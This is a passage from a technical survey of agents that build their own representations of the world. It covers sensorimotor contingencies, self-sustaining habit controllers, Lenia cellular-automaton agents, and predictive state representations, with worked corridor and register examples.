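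As the robot circles an object, it stores the positions of the echoes in what Georgeon and colleagues call a phenomenon, which represents the object by the interactions it affords. Errors in the robot's estimated position accumulate, so the program compares each new echo with the nearest one already stored. If they are close enough, it shifts the new echo and its estimate of the robot's own position by

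$$c = \kappa\,(x_{\text{near}} - x_{\text{new}})$$

where $\kappa$ is its confidence in the phenomenon, between 0 and 1. Suppose the two echoes are 10 centimetres apart. At a confidence of 0.1 the shift is 1 centimetre, so the new echo mainly changes the object's outline. At 0.9 it is 9 centimetres, so the program mostly keeps the outline and corrects the robot's position. Confidence rises each time the robot completes a circuit and recognises its starting point.

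The outlines were imprecise but good enough to tell one moneybox from two side by side. This is a useful result with such poor sensors, but it required a lot of built-in knowledge. The designers specified where each sensor sits on the robot and how to convert its readings to coordinates, and they gave the robot a tendency to circle objects. The method for recognising the starting point works only for convex objects.

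Georgeon and colleagues prefer to interpret data as information about the agent's experience of interacting with the world, rather than about features of the world. They want to avoid building into the algorithm the assumption that data describe such features. Yet the program turns an echo into a point at a measured distance in a given direction, which looks like information about a feature of the world. The robot learns the shapes of particular objects, but its designers supplied the space that contains them.

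### Enactive inference and active inference

Georgeon and colleagues describe the 2024 model as artificial "enactive inference". They credit the underlying theory to the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues. In this theory, interactions disturb the brain's activity, and the brain infers what in the world may have caused the disturbances.

The theory is closely related to active inference, Friston's account of perception and action as parts of a single process. *Geometry of Friston's active inference* (2018) gives a compact formal version, in which the agent optimises a combined objective both to infer probabilities for what it does not know and to choose actions. Unlike reinforcement learning in a POMDP, this setting has no explicit reward signal, but the agent can still depend on a designer's list of hidden states. Hemion similarly argues that predictive processing, the broader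 family of theories in which the brain estimates hidden causes, does not clearly explain how an agent without prior knowledge could learn what those causes are.

The 2022 robot chose its actions much as Ernest did, from weighted sequences. The confidence value is a simple substitute for a probability calculation. The robot mainly shares with active inference the idea of probing the world to find hidden causes.

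The choice of geometry can also affect what an agent does. *Action of the Euclidean versus projective group on an agent's internal space* compares two geometries for an active inference agent that searches for an object. In projective geometry, nearby things take up more room, as in a perspective drawing. This made the agent approach objects whose location was uncertain, because it expected to gain more information by getting closer. Euclidean geometry had no such effect. A designer who gives an agent a Euclidean internal space may therefore also influence what it explores.

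A robot could avoid this by inferring its geometry first. The IDEAL course, which describes Georgeon's earlier designs, left open how a robot could calibrate its spatial sensors by itself. Laflaquière and colleagues' method starts from uncalibrated data, but they tested it on an arm with a fixed base, where each joint setting put the retina in a definite place. A wheeled robot, however, can end up in a different place each time it carries out the same wheel command.

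## Habits and bodies that maintain themselves

Most of the agents described so far act in separate steps, trying something, receiving a result and then choosing again. An animal's muscles and senses change together continuously, so some researchers describe behaviour with differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes. Their models have no decision steps and no list of interactions to choose from. Several also have no valences set by a designer, and instead treat a behaviour as good for the agent if it keeps a pattern going.

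### Four kinds of sensorimotor contingency

O'Regan and Noë's term "sensorimotor contingency" turned out to cover several things. Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, separated four of them. They describe an agent in its surroundings with five groups of variables: the environment $e$, the body's position and posture $p$, the sensors $s$, internal activity such as that of neurons $a$, and motor commands $m$. In outline, with a dot for a rate of change,

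$$\dot e = E(e,p), \quad \dot s = S(e,a), \quad \dot a = A(a,s), \quad \dot m = M(a), \quad \dot p = B(m)$$

The equations form a loop, because motor commands move the body, which changes what the sensors receive. The four notions are then:

- The *sensorimotor environment* is what remains if we delete $\dot m = M(a)$ and let $m$ vary freely. It is a relation $f(s,m)=0$ between motor commands and sensory readings, with the body's position as a parameter. All agents with the same body and surroundings share it.
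- The *sensorimotor habitat* is the set of paths $(s(t),m(t))$ that the complete loop follows from a range of starting conditions.
- A *sensorimotor coordination* is a pattern within the habitat that occurs reliably and contributes to a task.
- A *sensorimotor strategy* is an arrangement of coordinations that the agent regularly uses because it does better by some norm, such as speed or effort.

When someone squeezes a sponge, the rise in pressure as the fingers close belongs to the sensorimotor environment. If the person tends to squeeze until the resistance reaches a certain level and then let go, the resulting rhythm belongs to the habitat. The rhythm becomes a coordination if the person uses the distance the fingers travel to tell soft sponges from hard ones. A worker with thousands of sponges to sort might settle on one quick squeeze each, which would be a strategy.

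In the three-cell corridor, the fact that stepping towards a wall produces a bump is part of the sensorimotor environment. The cycle "step, step, turn" is part of the habitat of an agent with a particular program. Most published examples, including O'Regan and Noë's straight line, describe the sensorimotor environment. They leave out why the agent moves as it does, so they cannot explain why people squeeze sponges and stroke tables rather than the reverse. Pak notes that usage has shifted since 2013 and reduces the four notions to two: "constraints", which follow immediately from physical laws, and "habits", which unfold over time.

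Buhrmann and colleagues tested their definitions on a simulated agent that moves along a circular track past a bell-shaped object. Its task is to settle near the peak if the bell is narrow and move away if the bell is wide. The agent's one sensor registers how fast the distance to the object's surface is changing. The sensor feeds a single internal neuron, which also feeds back to itself and drives a motor neuron that sets the agent's velocity. An evolutionary algorithm tuned the connections.

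For a bell of height $h$ and width $w$, the sensorimotor environment is

$$s = v\,G'(p), \qquad G(p) = h\,e^{-p^2/2w^2}$$

where $v$ is the agent's velocity and $p$ its position relative to the peak. The signal is strongest at a distance $w$ from the peak, where its size is about $0.61\,vh/w$. A slow pass over a narrow bell can therefore produce the same reading as a fast pass over a wide one, and no single reading reveals which bell it is.

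To explain how the agent tells narrow bells from wide ones, Buhrmann and colleagues held the sensory input at a series of fixed values and calculated the velocity at which the agent would settle for each. They found only two such velocities, about 0.6 and −0.2. Since neither is zero, the agent can stay near a peak only by switching back and forth between them. On a narrow bell, its first approach carries it far enough to start this alternation. On a wide bell, the same approach carries it less far through the corresponding region, and the agent settles at one of the two velocities and moves away. Both behaviours are coordinations because they are reliable and serve the task, which is too simple to need a strategy.

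The oscillation is a property of the whole loop, since the network settles to a steady velocity whenever its input stays constant. Buhrmann and colleagues conclude that nothing in the network represents the regularities the agent exploits. This is plausible for such a small network, although the internal neuron carries some information about the past. For some inputs, the agent could settle at either velocity, depending on what happened before. In POMDP terms, the neuron's activity is a simple agent state.

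The five groups of variables also form a continuous state space. Buhrmann and colleagues call the division between agent and environment "conventional" and ask only that the modeller keep to it. The modeller also chose the task, by using an evolutionary algorithm to select agents that could tell the bells apart.

### A habit that keeps itself going

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, built a robot controller with no task or reward. They compare it to grass that people walk across. The more people use a path, the less grass grows there, and the more likely others are to take it.

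The controller works in a space with one axis for each sensor and motor, all scaled from 0 to 1. A point $x$ in this space gives the current readings of all of them. As the robot moves, the controller stores nodes. Each node $N$ has a position $N_p$, which is the point where the robot was, a velocity $N_v$, which is how the readings were changing there, and a weight $N_w$, which starts at 0. Two functions determine how much a node counts:

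$$d(N_p,x) = \frac{2}{1+e^{1000\,\lVert N_p-x\rVert^2}}, \qquad \omega(N_w) = \frac{2}{1+e^{-0.0025\,N_w}}$$

The factor $d(N_p,x)$ is 1 when the robot is exactly at the node and practically 0 at a distance of 0.1. The factor $\omega(N_w)$ is 1 for a new node, and moves towards 2 as the weight rises or towards 0 as it falls. The local density $\phi(x)$ is the sum of $\omega(N_w)\,d(N_p,x)$ over all nodes. The controller adds a node only where the density is below 1.

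Ten time units after its creation, a node starts to influence the motors. Their settings $\mu$ change at the rate

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = \frac{1}{\phi(x)} \sum_N \omega(N_w)\,d(N_p,x)\,\bigl(N_v + \Gamma_N\bigr)^{\mu}$$

where the superscript selects the motor components. The term $N_v$ repeats the movement the robot made last time. The term $\Gamma_N$ pulls it sideways towards the node, which corrects small deviations from the old path. Meanwhile each node's weight changes according to

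$$\frac{dN_w}{dt} = -1 + 10\,d(N_p,x)$$

A node's weight rises by 9 per time unit while the robot is exactly on the node and falls by 1 while the robot is far away. Gain and loss balance at a distance of about 0.054. If the robot repeats a cycle, a node keeps its weight only if $d$ averages at least 0.1 over the cycle. A new node that the robot never revisits has an $\omega$ of about 0.15 after 1,000 time units.

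A disused habit can still guide the robot, however. Because the motor equation divides by $\phi(x)$, a node's weight matters only relative to its neighbours' weights. If a whole group of nodes has faded and nothing nearby has replaced it, the group would steer a returning robot much as before. An old habit therefore loses its influence mainly when the robot does something else in the same sensorimotor conditions.

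In the first experiment, the robot moved along a line with a lamp on it. For 20 time units, a training program drove it back and forth on one side of the lamp, between 1.5 and 3.5 units away. The controller then took over and continued the movement at about the same distance, amplitude and frequency, although the training had included only about one and a half oscillations. When Egbert and Barandiaran put the robot back at its starting point, it soon resumed the movement.

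The second robot had two wheels and two directional light sensors. Training programs made it approach the lamp directly, approach it with a wiggle, or avoid it, each for 100 time units. After training, it continued each behaviour for longer than unvisited nodes remain effective, even though Egbert and Barandiaran moved it to a random place every 50 time units. The nodes produced behaviour that brought the robot back to them often enough to preserve them.

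Egbert and Barandiaran then left out the training and filled the controller with 5,000 nodes from random walks. The robot still fell into repeated patterns, such as driving round the lamp in a square with rounded corners. Some patterns did not last. In one, the robot turned in tight loops that brought it slightly closer to the lamp each time, until it reached a region where other nodes controlled its movement. With other random nodes, robots developed habits that kept them away from the lamp. A later study, *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, compared robots that see with robots that hear and found that the surroundings and the senses limit which habits are possible. Habits formed with the same sense resembled one another more than habits formed with different senses.

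The controller has no list of situations, and Egbert and Barandiaran sorted the robot's habits into types by eye. But they fixed the axes of its sensorimotor space, the scale of each axis and the measure of distance. These choices matter because the robot revisits a point only if two experiences are close by that measure. With about ten distinguishable places along each axis, four axes give 10,000 regions and ten axes give ten billion. Egbert and Barandiaran expect more axes to make it harder to return to familiar states, though regularities in the environment may help.

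The controller's response depends only on the current readings and the stored nodes. Egbert and Barandiaran point out that it could not learn to change the size of a fast oscillation after ten seconds, because the readings don't show how much time has passed. A corridor agent that responds only to its last interaction misses the best cycle for a similar reason.

### Bodies in a cellular automaton

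Egbert and Barandiaran's robot has a body from the start. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, looked for agents in a simulated world that initially contains no bodies, sensors or motors. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same rule, each according to the cells around it. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell is on or off. Hamon and colleagues used Lenia, a continuous relative in which each cell has a value between 0 and 1. Without obstacles, the update is

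$$A^{t+1} = \Bigl[\,A^t + \sum_{k=1}^{10} h_k\,g_k(K_k * A^t)\Bigr]_0^1$$

Here $K_k * A^t$ is a weighted sum of the values around each cell, $g_k$ converts it into growth or decay, $h_k$ is the strength of the $k$th rule, and the brackets keep the result between 0 and 1. A second layer of the grid contains obstacles, which destroy any matter that enters them.

Hamon and colleagues count a pattern as a sensorimotor agent if it forms its own body, holds together and behaves usefully in response to its surroundings. In practice, it must be compact and stable, move, and survive at least 95% of trials among obstacles. A pattern in Lenia moves by growing at the front and dying at the back. Sensorimotor agents are hard to find because a small change in the rule can upset this balance and make the pattern vanish or fill the grid.

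The search adjusted 132 parameters of the rule together with a starting pattern of 40 by 40 cells. It began with 40 random settings and recorded where each pattern's centre of mass ended up after 50 time steps. It then repeated four steps 120 times:

1. Choose a target position, usually a little beyond those already reached.
2. Take the stored setting whose pattern came closest to the target.
3. Adjust this setting by gradient descent, often after a random mutation, so that the final state looks more like a disk at the target.
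4. Test the new setting with 20 arrangements of obstacles and store the result.

Only one half of the grid contained obstacles during the search. Early targets lay in the empty half, so patterns first had to move, then move faster, and only later cope with damage.

Ten runs produced 1,600 settings, of which 486 gave stable moving patterns and 261 passed the obstacle test. A random search with the same amount of computation tried 117,000 settings and found 30 stable moving patterns, 20 of which passed. Each of the obstacle test's 50 trials lasted 2,000 steps, forty times as long as a simulation during the search, with 24 obstacles on the grid, one of them directly in the pattern's path.

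Hamon and colleagues then tested the ten best patterns under conditions absent from the search. Nearly all survived with 48 obstacles, and they were also robust to random cell update times and noisy starting patterns. Many also worked at a smaller or larger scale. Fast-moving obstacles, strong noise and extreme shrinking destroyed some of them. Several patterns remained separate individuals when they met others of the same kind, and some collisions produced a third individual.

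These patterns detect an obstacle only through the damage it does to them. When Hamon and colleagues erased part of a pattern by hand, with no obstacle present, it regrew and changed direction. The pattern therefore repairs its body and avoids obstacles through the same process, and no part of it serves as a sensor or a controller.

The model lacks even the set of interactions that the EMDP has. It contains no actions or observations until an observer draws a boundary around the pattern, so an agent has no ready-made set of histories from which to build its states. The modeller, however, still has a complete state space, the values of all the cells. Hamon and colleagues therefore give the agent less to start with than any of the earlier models do, but they keep the designer's description of the world.

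They also found agents by changing the laws of the world. Each setting they found is a different set of laws, and the pattern cannot change those laws or learn the way Ernest does. The results are good evidence that simple local rules can support robust bodies, but they do not explain how an agent could adapt to a world whose laws it cannot change.

### Persistence as a standard

Enactivists hope that self-maintenance can explain why some outcomes are good or bad for an agent. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* describes a view on which a habit prompts the agent to exercise it, and exercising it sustains the habit. The agent may then prefer one of two equally effective actions because it is habitual, and the habit becomes a source of norms alongside the body's needs.

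Di Paolo, Barandiaran and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach*, developed a mathematical version of this idea from Piaget's theory. They describe an organised skill as a cycle:

$$A \times A' \to B \times B' \to C \times C' \to A \times A'$$

Each unprimed letter stands for a class of sensorimotor coordinations, and the matching primed letter stands for what the environment does meanwhile. In bouncing a ball, $A$ might be pushing the ball down and $A'$ its fall to the floor. The skill works if each coordination and its environmental counterpart keep each other within their usual range, and if together they lead to the next stage. A much heavier ball breaks the first condition because the usual push no longer controls it. A sloping floor breaks the second because a normal push no longer brings the ball back to the hand. In either case the cycle fails to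 close, which is a failure regardless of any score set by a designer, and the agent has to change something in itself to restore the cycle.

But persistence alone seems too weak a standard. A rock persists, but nothing is good or bad for it. Smoking is a very persistent habit that is bad for the smoker. Egbert and Barandiaran acknowledge that habits can harm the organism that has them. By this standard, all lasting routines would also be equally successful, so Ernest's poorest repeated sequence would be as good as its best.

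In reply, enactivists first distinguish lasting from maintaining oneself. A rock does nothing to stay in existence, whereas a habit would fade if the agent stopped practising it. This distinction deals with the rock but not with the smoker, whose habit does sustain itself. To explain what is wrong with smoking, enactivists can appeal to the whole of which a habit is a part. Di Paolo and colleagues note Piaget's suggestion that the cycle ultimately preserves the conditions in which an organism or cognitive system as a whole can survive. Smoking threatens the body on which it and every other habit depend, so it is bad by the standard of the whole. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether a single habit is enough for agency or whether agency requires a set of habits that regulate one another.

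I think this reply is reasonable as philosophy, but neither model yet puts it into practice. Egbert and Barandiaran's robot has no body that can fail. Its light-seeking and light-avoiding habits both lasted, and nothing in the model makes one better than the other. The patterns in Lenia can die, but they have no need to go anywhere. The random search found many stable patterns that stayed where they were, which Hamon and colleagues excluded because they were looking for movement. Hamon and colleagues suggest that future worlds should require food or conserve matter. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) had already described a version in which the total mass stays constant and patterns of different kinds can compete for it. Scarcity would give a pattern a reason to move. But if several ways of living all kept it alive, self-maintenance would still not rank them, whereas a designer's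 valences would.

Di Paolo and colleagues' test of whether a cycle closes also requires someone to define the cycle's stages. They concede that the distinction between stages "must somehow be pre-given", from either the agent's or an observer's point of view. An observer can easily separate pushing a ball from waiting for it to return, but an agent with no description of its world would have to discover these stages itself.

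## States made of predictions

An agent that has to discover its own situations needs a way to tell when two moments belong to the same one. Computer scientists, working largely apart from enactivism, define two moments as the same situation if anything the agent could do next would have the same results, with the same probabilities, in both. A state is then a set of predictions about what the agent would sense if it acted in particular ways. The agent needs no list of hidden states, and there are theorems about how many predictions are enough.

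### Tests on an unknown machine

Rivest and Schapire (1994), in *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, imagined a robot that wanders through an unknown environment and has to work out how the environment behaves. They recommended Drescher's account of this problem but chose a simpler version in which they could prove results. Their environment is a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states in which each action leads to one definite next state. In each state, the robot has certain yes-or-no sensations. The robot can't reset the machine, so it has to learn from a single unbroken run of experience.

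A test is a sequence of actions followed by one sensation. It succeeds if the robot would have that sensation after those actions. Two tests are equivalent if they give the same result from every state. The environment's diversity is the number of classes of equivalent tests.

For example, suppose the robot sees only the leftmost bit of an $n$-bit register. It can flip that bit or rotate the register one place left or right, with the end bit wrapping round. The register has $2^n$ states but a diversity of only $2n$, because each test succeeds either exactly when a particular bit is 1 or exactly when it is 0. The test "rotate left, see 1" succeeds if the second bit is 1, and "rotate left, flip, see 1" succeeds if it is 0. With ten bits, there are 1,024 states and 20 classes of tests.

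The robot can predict the result of any test from the current result of each class. If it takes action $b$, the new result of a test $t$ is the old result of "$b$, then $t$". That longer test also belongs to one of the classes, so the robot only has to copy values from class to class to update the results. With this representation, Rivest and Schapire's program learned to predict an environment based on Rubik's Cube, which has about $10^{19}$ states. It took about two minutes on a small computer of the time and visited roughly one state in every $10^{14}$.

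Diversity can also exceed the number of states, and may be as high as 2 to the power of that number. Suppose the corridor agent could always feel whether a wall is directly ahead. It can distinguish only three situations, but there are six classes of tests:

| Test | Free cells ahead when it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Feel wall | 0 |
| Turn, feel wall | 2 |
| Step, feel wall | 0 or 1 |
| Turn, step, feel wall | 1 or 2 |
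| Step, step, feel wall | Any number (always succeeds) |
| Step, turn, feel wall | Never succeeds |

Some of these are redundant. "Turn, feel wall" succeeds exactly when "step, feel wall" fails, so an agent that could subtract either result from 1 to get the other would not need to store both.

### Predictive state representations

Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, allowed this kind of arithmetic and extended the idea to environments that involve chance. In their version, a test $t$ is a sequence of actions and observations, $a_1o_1a_2o_2\ldots a_ko_k$. Its prediction after a history $h$ is the probability of getting all those observations if the agent takes those actions:

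$$p(t \mid h) = \Pr(o_1 \ldots o_k \mid h, a_1 \ldots a_k)$$

A set $Q$ of tests is a set of core tests if their predictions determine the predictions of all other tests. The agent can then use the list of core predictions, $p(Q \mid h)$, as its state. This is a predictive state representation (PSR). In a linear PSR, the prediction of any other test is a weighted sum of the core predictions, with weights $m_t$ that stay the same for every history:

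$$p(t \mid h) = p(Q \mid h) \cdot m_t$$

After the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, the new prediction of each core test $q$ is

$$p(q \mid hao) = \frac{p(aoq \mid h)}{p(ao \mid h)} = \frac{p(Q \mid h) \cdot m_{aoq}}{p(Q \mid h) \cdot m_{ao}}$$

The numerator is the probability of observing $o$ and then passing the test $q$, and the denominator is the probability of observing $o$. This update has the same form as the belief update in a POMDP, but every probability concerns something the agent could observe. The weights can also be negative, unlike a POMDP's transition probabilities.

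Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, derived the same model from an infinite table, the system-dynamics matrix. It has a row for every history and a column for every test, and each entry is the prediction of that test after that history. They regard the matrix as the system itself, not a model of it. The matrix contains the same information as Bowling and Elelimy's environment.

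The rank of the matrix is the smallest number of columns whose weighted sums can produce all the others. The tests that label those columns are core tests. Singh and colleagues proved that a system whose matrix has rank $k$ has a linear PSR with $k$ core tests and none with fewer.

Littman and colleagues proved that if a POMDP with $n$ hidden states describes the system, the rank is at most $n$, so $n$ core tests are enough. Each test has an outcome vector, which lists the probability that the test succeeds from each hidden state. At most $n$ of these vectors can be independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A largest independent set therefore contains at most $n$ tests, and the outcome vector of any other test is a weighted sum of theirs. An agent's prediction for a test is the average of the test's outcome vector, weighted by the agent's belief about the hidden states.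 The same weights therefore combine the predictions for the tests in the set into the right prediction for the other test, whatever the agent believes.

### The corridor in three numbers

The designer's six corridor states form three pairs whose members an agent cannot tell apart by experience: 3E and 1W have a wall ahead, 2E and 2W have one free cell ahead, and 1E and 3W have two. Rivest and Schapire call an automaton reduced if, for every pair of states, some test distinguishes them, so the six-state corridor is not reduced.

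Three core tests are enough: one that is always true, "touch gives wall", and "turn, then touch gives wall". The last two test for a wall ahead and a wall behind. The first three columns of numbers below give the agent's state after four histories, starting from equal probabilities for the designer's six states. The final column shows another test as an example.

| History | Always true | Touch gives wall | Turn, then touch gives wall | Step succeeds, then touch gives wall |
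|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Touch empty | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Touch empty, step | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Touch wall | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the last number equals the first minus the second minus the third, so its weights are 1, −1 and −1. The test succeeds only if exactly one free cell lies ahead, which happens when no wall is directly ahead or directly behind.

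To update its state after a successful step, the agent divides this final number by the probability that a step succeeds, which is 1 minus the prediction for "touch gives wall". After "touch empty", a step is certain to succeed, so the new prediction for a wall ahead is 1/2 ÷ 1 = 1/2. The prediction for a wall behind falls to 0 because the agent has just left a free cell there. If the agent had stepped successfully at the start without touching, the new prediction for a wall ahead would also be 1/2, from 1/3 ÷ 2/3. The two histories lead to the same state because they give the same predictions for everything the agent could do next.

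Drescher's synthetic items for "wall ahead" and "wall behind" would come close to this, but a PSR stores exact probabilities, and a theorem guarantees that nothing is missing from the state.

The reduction to three depends on what the agent can sense. If the designer rewards the agent whenever an action leaves it in the easternmost cell, and the agent senses the reward, then east and west differ and it needs six core tests. If it doesn't sense the reward, three tests still predict all its observations but not its reward. A POMDP planner that knew it had started in 1E could keep track of which end was which and collect the reward, but the three predictions are the same at both ends. Littman and colleagues considered only prediction, not reward. Georgeon's valences avoid the problem because they depend only on enacted interactions.

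### How small a predictive state can be

In the corridor, a PSR has fewer tests than the designer had states mainly because the designer's description was redundant. For the $n$-bit register, a linear PSR doesn't achieve the reduction that Rivest and Schapire did. Rudary and Singh found in *A Nonlinear Predictive State Representation* that it needs $2^n$ core tests, as many as there are hidden states.

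The reason is that a PSR has to predict whole sequences of observations, and the separate probabilities of the bits do not determine the probabilities of these sequences. Suppose each of the first two bits is 1 with probability 1/2. The probability of seeing 1, rotating left and seeing 1 again is 1/4 if the bits are independent and 1/2 if they are always equal.

Rudary and Singh therefore returned to tests that record only a final observation, but kept weighted sums. In a deterministic system with a known starting state, these tests are enough, and a register of $n$ bits needs only $n+1$ of them. The ten-bit register has 1,024 core tests in a linear PSR, 20 classes of tests in Rivest and Schapire's representation and 11 core tests in this one. To predict a sequence, however, the agent must multiply predictions, so the representation is no longer linear. An agent new to the register must also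 find out its contents before it can use the method.

The float/reset example shows what a PSR can do that a fixed-length memory can't. It has five states in a row. The action "float" moves the system one place left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The agent observes 1 if it resets when the system is already there, and 0 otherwise. Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to give 1. The probability falls to 1/2 after one or two floats, 3/8 after three or four and 5/16 after five or six, and it keeps falling towards 1/5. An agent that remembers only its last ten actions and observations can't distinguish eleven floats since the last reset from thirteen, although the probabilities differ slightly. A linear PSR with five core tests predicts all the probabilities correctly. In principle, two tests are enough if the agent can use nonlinear calculations.

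Some systems have no finite list of hidden states. Jaeger (2000), in *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, gives the example of a "probability clock", which has no actions and produces a stream of two symbols, *a* and *b*. In Jaeger's models, each symbol has a matrix that updates a short list of numbers when the symbol appears. The clock's list has three numbers, which you can picture as an arrow in space. A *b* returns the arrow to its starting position, and an *a* turns it by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) around a fixed axis. According to Jaeger's matrices, the probability that the next symbol is *a* after 0 to 7 *a*'s in a row is about 0.55, 0.40, 0.31, 0.37, 0.73, 0.79, 0.60 and 0.44, respectively. With more *a*'s, it continues to rise and fall about every six steps.

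No model with finitely many hidden states can reproduce this exactly. With $n$ hidden states, every belief is a mixture of $n$ extreme cases, so the possible beliefs form a shape with at most $n$ corners. Each *a* turns this shape by 1 radian, and the turned shape has to fit inside the original. But 1 radian is not a rational fraction of a full circle, so only a round shape, which would need infinitely many corners, fits inside itself after such a turn.

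The three numbers are a complete state for the clock, so the clock does not support claim (c), that no complete state set exists even for the modeller. A modeller can therefore have an exact and very small description of a system without any finite list of hidden states.

The drawback of this generality is that the matrices may contain negative numbers, and Jaeger had no general way to check whether a given set of them yields valid probabilities. An error in the clock example went unnoticed for years. In *An improved probability clock* (2012), Jaeger reported that the original version is valid with an angle of 1 radian but gives negative "probabilities" for some other angles. A different starting position for the arrow solves the problem for every angle.

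### Finding the tests

Littman and colleagues give a procedure for finding core tests. It extends an existing test by adding one action and observation at the front, and keeps the longer test if its outcome vector is independent of those found so far. It stops when no extension produces an independent vector. No core test found this way is longer than the number of hidden states. But the outcome vectors come from a POMDP, so the procedure requires the list of states that the agent is supposed to do without. The procedure shows that a small predictive state exists, but does not show how an agent could find it.

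When there are no actions, an agent can learn by counting. Jaeger illustrates this with the sequence *abbbaaaabaabbbabbbbb*. First count how often each symbol directly follows each other symbol, leaving out the last symbol in the sequence. Then count how often they occur with an *a* between them. With a column for the earlier symbol and a row for the later one, the two sets of counts are

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 4 & 7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_a = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

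The estimated matrix for *a* is

$$W_a V^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 3/8 & 1/8 \\ 5/8 & -1/8 \end{pmatrix}$$

This requires no guess about hidden states and no repeated adjustment. The modeller must still choose which short sequences to count and how many numbers the state should contain. Jaeger found that the choice of sequences considerably affects the quality of the result.

Actions complicate the counting, because how often a sequence occurs depends on which actions the agent tends to take. *Learning Predictive Representations from a History* (Wiewiora, 2005) estimates a test's probability by dividing the number of times the whole sequence occurred by the number of times the agent took those actions. This works only if the agent has some chance of taking every action, whatever has happened. The method arranges the estimates in a table, with recent experiences as rows and tests as columns,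 and looks for independent columns.

The table can become very large. For a system of rank $k$, Wiewiora guarantees that all sequences of up to $k-1$ action-observation pairs are enough. The corridor has five possible pairs and rank 3, so the guarantee requires 31 sequences. With five pairs and rank 10, it would require about 2.4 million. Wiewiora expects far fewer to be enough in most cases, but an agent doesn't know in advance which ones.

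Random error is another difficulty, because two columns that are truly equal will almost always differ a little in the data. The agent must decide which differences are real. If it requires too much evidence, it merges situations it should keep apart, and if it requires too little, it creates states out of noise.

Even in a deterministic environment, Rivest and Schapire point out, an agent may be unable to compare two tests because it never reaches a state in which their results differ. And once it has carried out one test, it usually can't return to the same state to try the other. They solved both problems for environments in which no action leads from two different states to the same one. The corridor is not such an environment, because a step leaves the agent directly in front of the wall whether it started one cell away or was already there and bumped into it.

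*Learning Predictive State Representations* (Singh, Littman and colleagues, 2003) introduced the first learning algorithm for PSRs. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights as experience comes in but, as Wiewiora notes, does not change how much the model can represent. Later researchers turned to spectral methods, which look for a small set of numbers linking past observations to future ones. According to *Reduced-Rank Hidden Markov Models*, these methods can't get stuck in a poor solution and converge on the right model with enough data, but with limited data they don't usually find the model that makes the data most probable.

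An agent satisfies claim (b) if it finds its own core tests, because its experience then determines which histories it treats alike, but not if a designer derives the tests from a POMDP and supplies them. In both cases, someone has already fixed the possible actions and observations.

### Learning how to update a state

A PSR is one kind of agent state. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) objects that reinforcement learning has a standard model of the environment, the MDP, but not of the agent. Bowling and Elelimy's history process, in which only the agent has states, partly corrects this, but it keeps the grouping of histories fixed.

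Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn the grouping as well as the policy. At each step it draws a new internal state $S_t$ from probabilities that depend on its last state, its last action and the new observation, and then draws an action that depends only on the new state:

$$S_t \sim \nu(\cdot \mid S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t), \qquad A_t \sim \phi(\cdot \mid S_t)$$

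The learning rule treats a change of internal state much like an action. After each episode, it adjusts $\nu$ and $\phi$ to make the state changes and actions that preceded high rewards more likely. Kar and colleagues proved that this process approaches a point where small adjustments no longer help, though better solutions may exist.

They argue that prediction is only an intermediate goal, and that accurate prediction may require a larger state than good behaviour does. Suppose a loudspeaker in the corridor plays a repeating tune of a thousand different notes, which affects nothing else. An agent that predicts all its observations has to track its position in the tune. An agent that learns from valences alone can ignore the tune and repeat the best cycle, two steps and a turn, with three internal states. But if the designer later gave some of the notes a valence, the first agent could use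 what it had learned, while the second would have to learn new states.

On five tasks that require memory, this method did better than two versions of a method that learns its state by prediction, with states of comparable size. This is good evidence that prediction is not always the best way to form a state for a single task. A designer still has to decide how many internal states the agent may use.

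An agent can also form states by keeping several copies of an ambiguous observation, one for each context in which it occurs. In the corridor, for example, it could keep one copy of "step" for steps that follow a turn and another for steps that follow a step. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (Pazem, Krumm and colleagues, 2024) presents agents that learn to do this. They reward themselves for accurate predictions and use no neural networks. The agents removed all the ambiguity in a task that required well-timed responses and in a grid where some places looked alike. They could then plan how to reach any observation the experimenters chose as a goal.

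These agents learn a model with the form of a POMDP, but its hidden states belong to the agent and generally differ from the environment's. An agent can therefore use a POMDP whose states nobody gave it, so the enactive objection doesn't apply to POMDPs as such. Learning a POMDP may be hard, however. In 2001 Littman and colleagues reported that algorithms for doing so worked only if their starting guesses were already roughly right, and the two tasks in Pazem and colleagues' study are small.

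*Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* (Wang and Li, 2025) may offer better tests by converting ordinary MDPs into problems that require memory. One method adds earlier states to the current one, so the agent receives a mixture and can recover the original state from its full history but not from the latest observation. Because the underlying task stays the same, any drop in performance measures how well the agent remembers and decodes its observations.

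### One alphabet or two

In a PSR, actions are part of the definition of a state. "Wall behind" means the agent would feel a wall if it turned and touched. This is close to O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor contingencies and to Georgeon's interactions. But a PSR starts with separate lists of actions and observations, whereas a radically interactionist agent has only one list, of interactions.

If the agent's policy is fixed, the agent and its environment together produce a stream of action-observation pairs, and each pair can be treated as a single symbol. Wiewiora defines a rank $f$ for policies in much the same way as for environments. An environment of rank $k$ under a policy of rank $f$ produces a stream of rank at most $k \times f$. A policy that depends only on the latest observation has rank 1, so in the corridor it produces a stream of rank 3 or less. Merging the two lists therefore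 still allows an exact and finite model.

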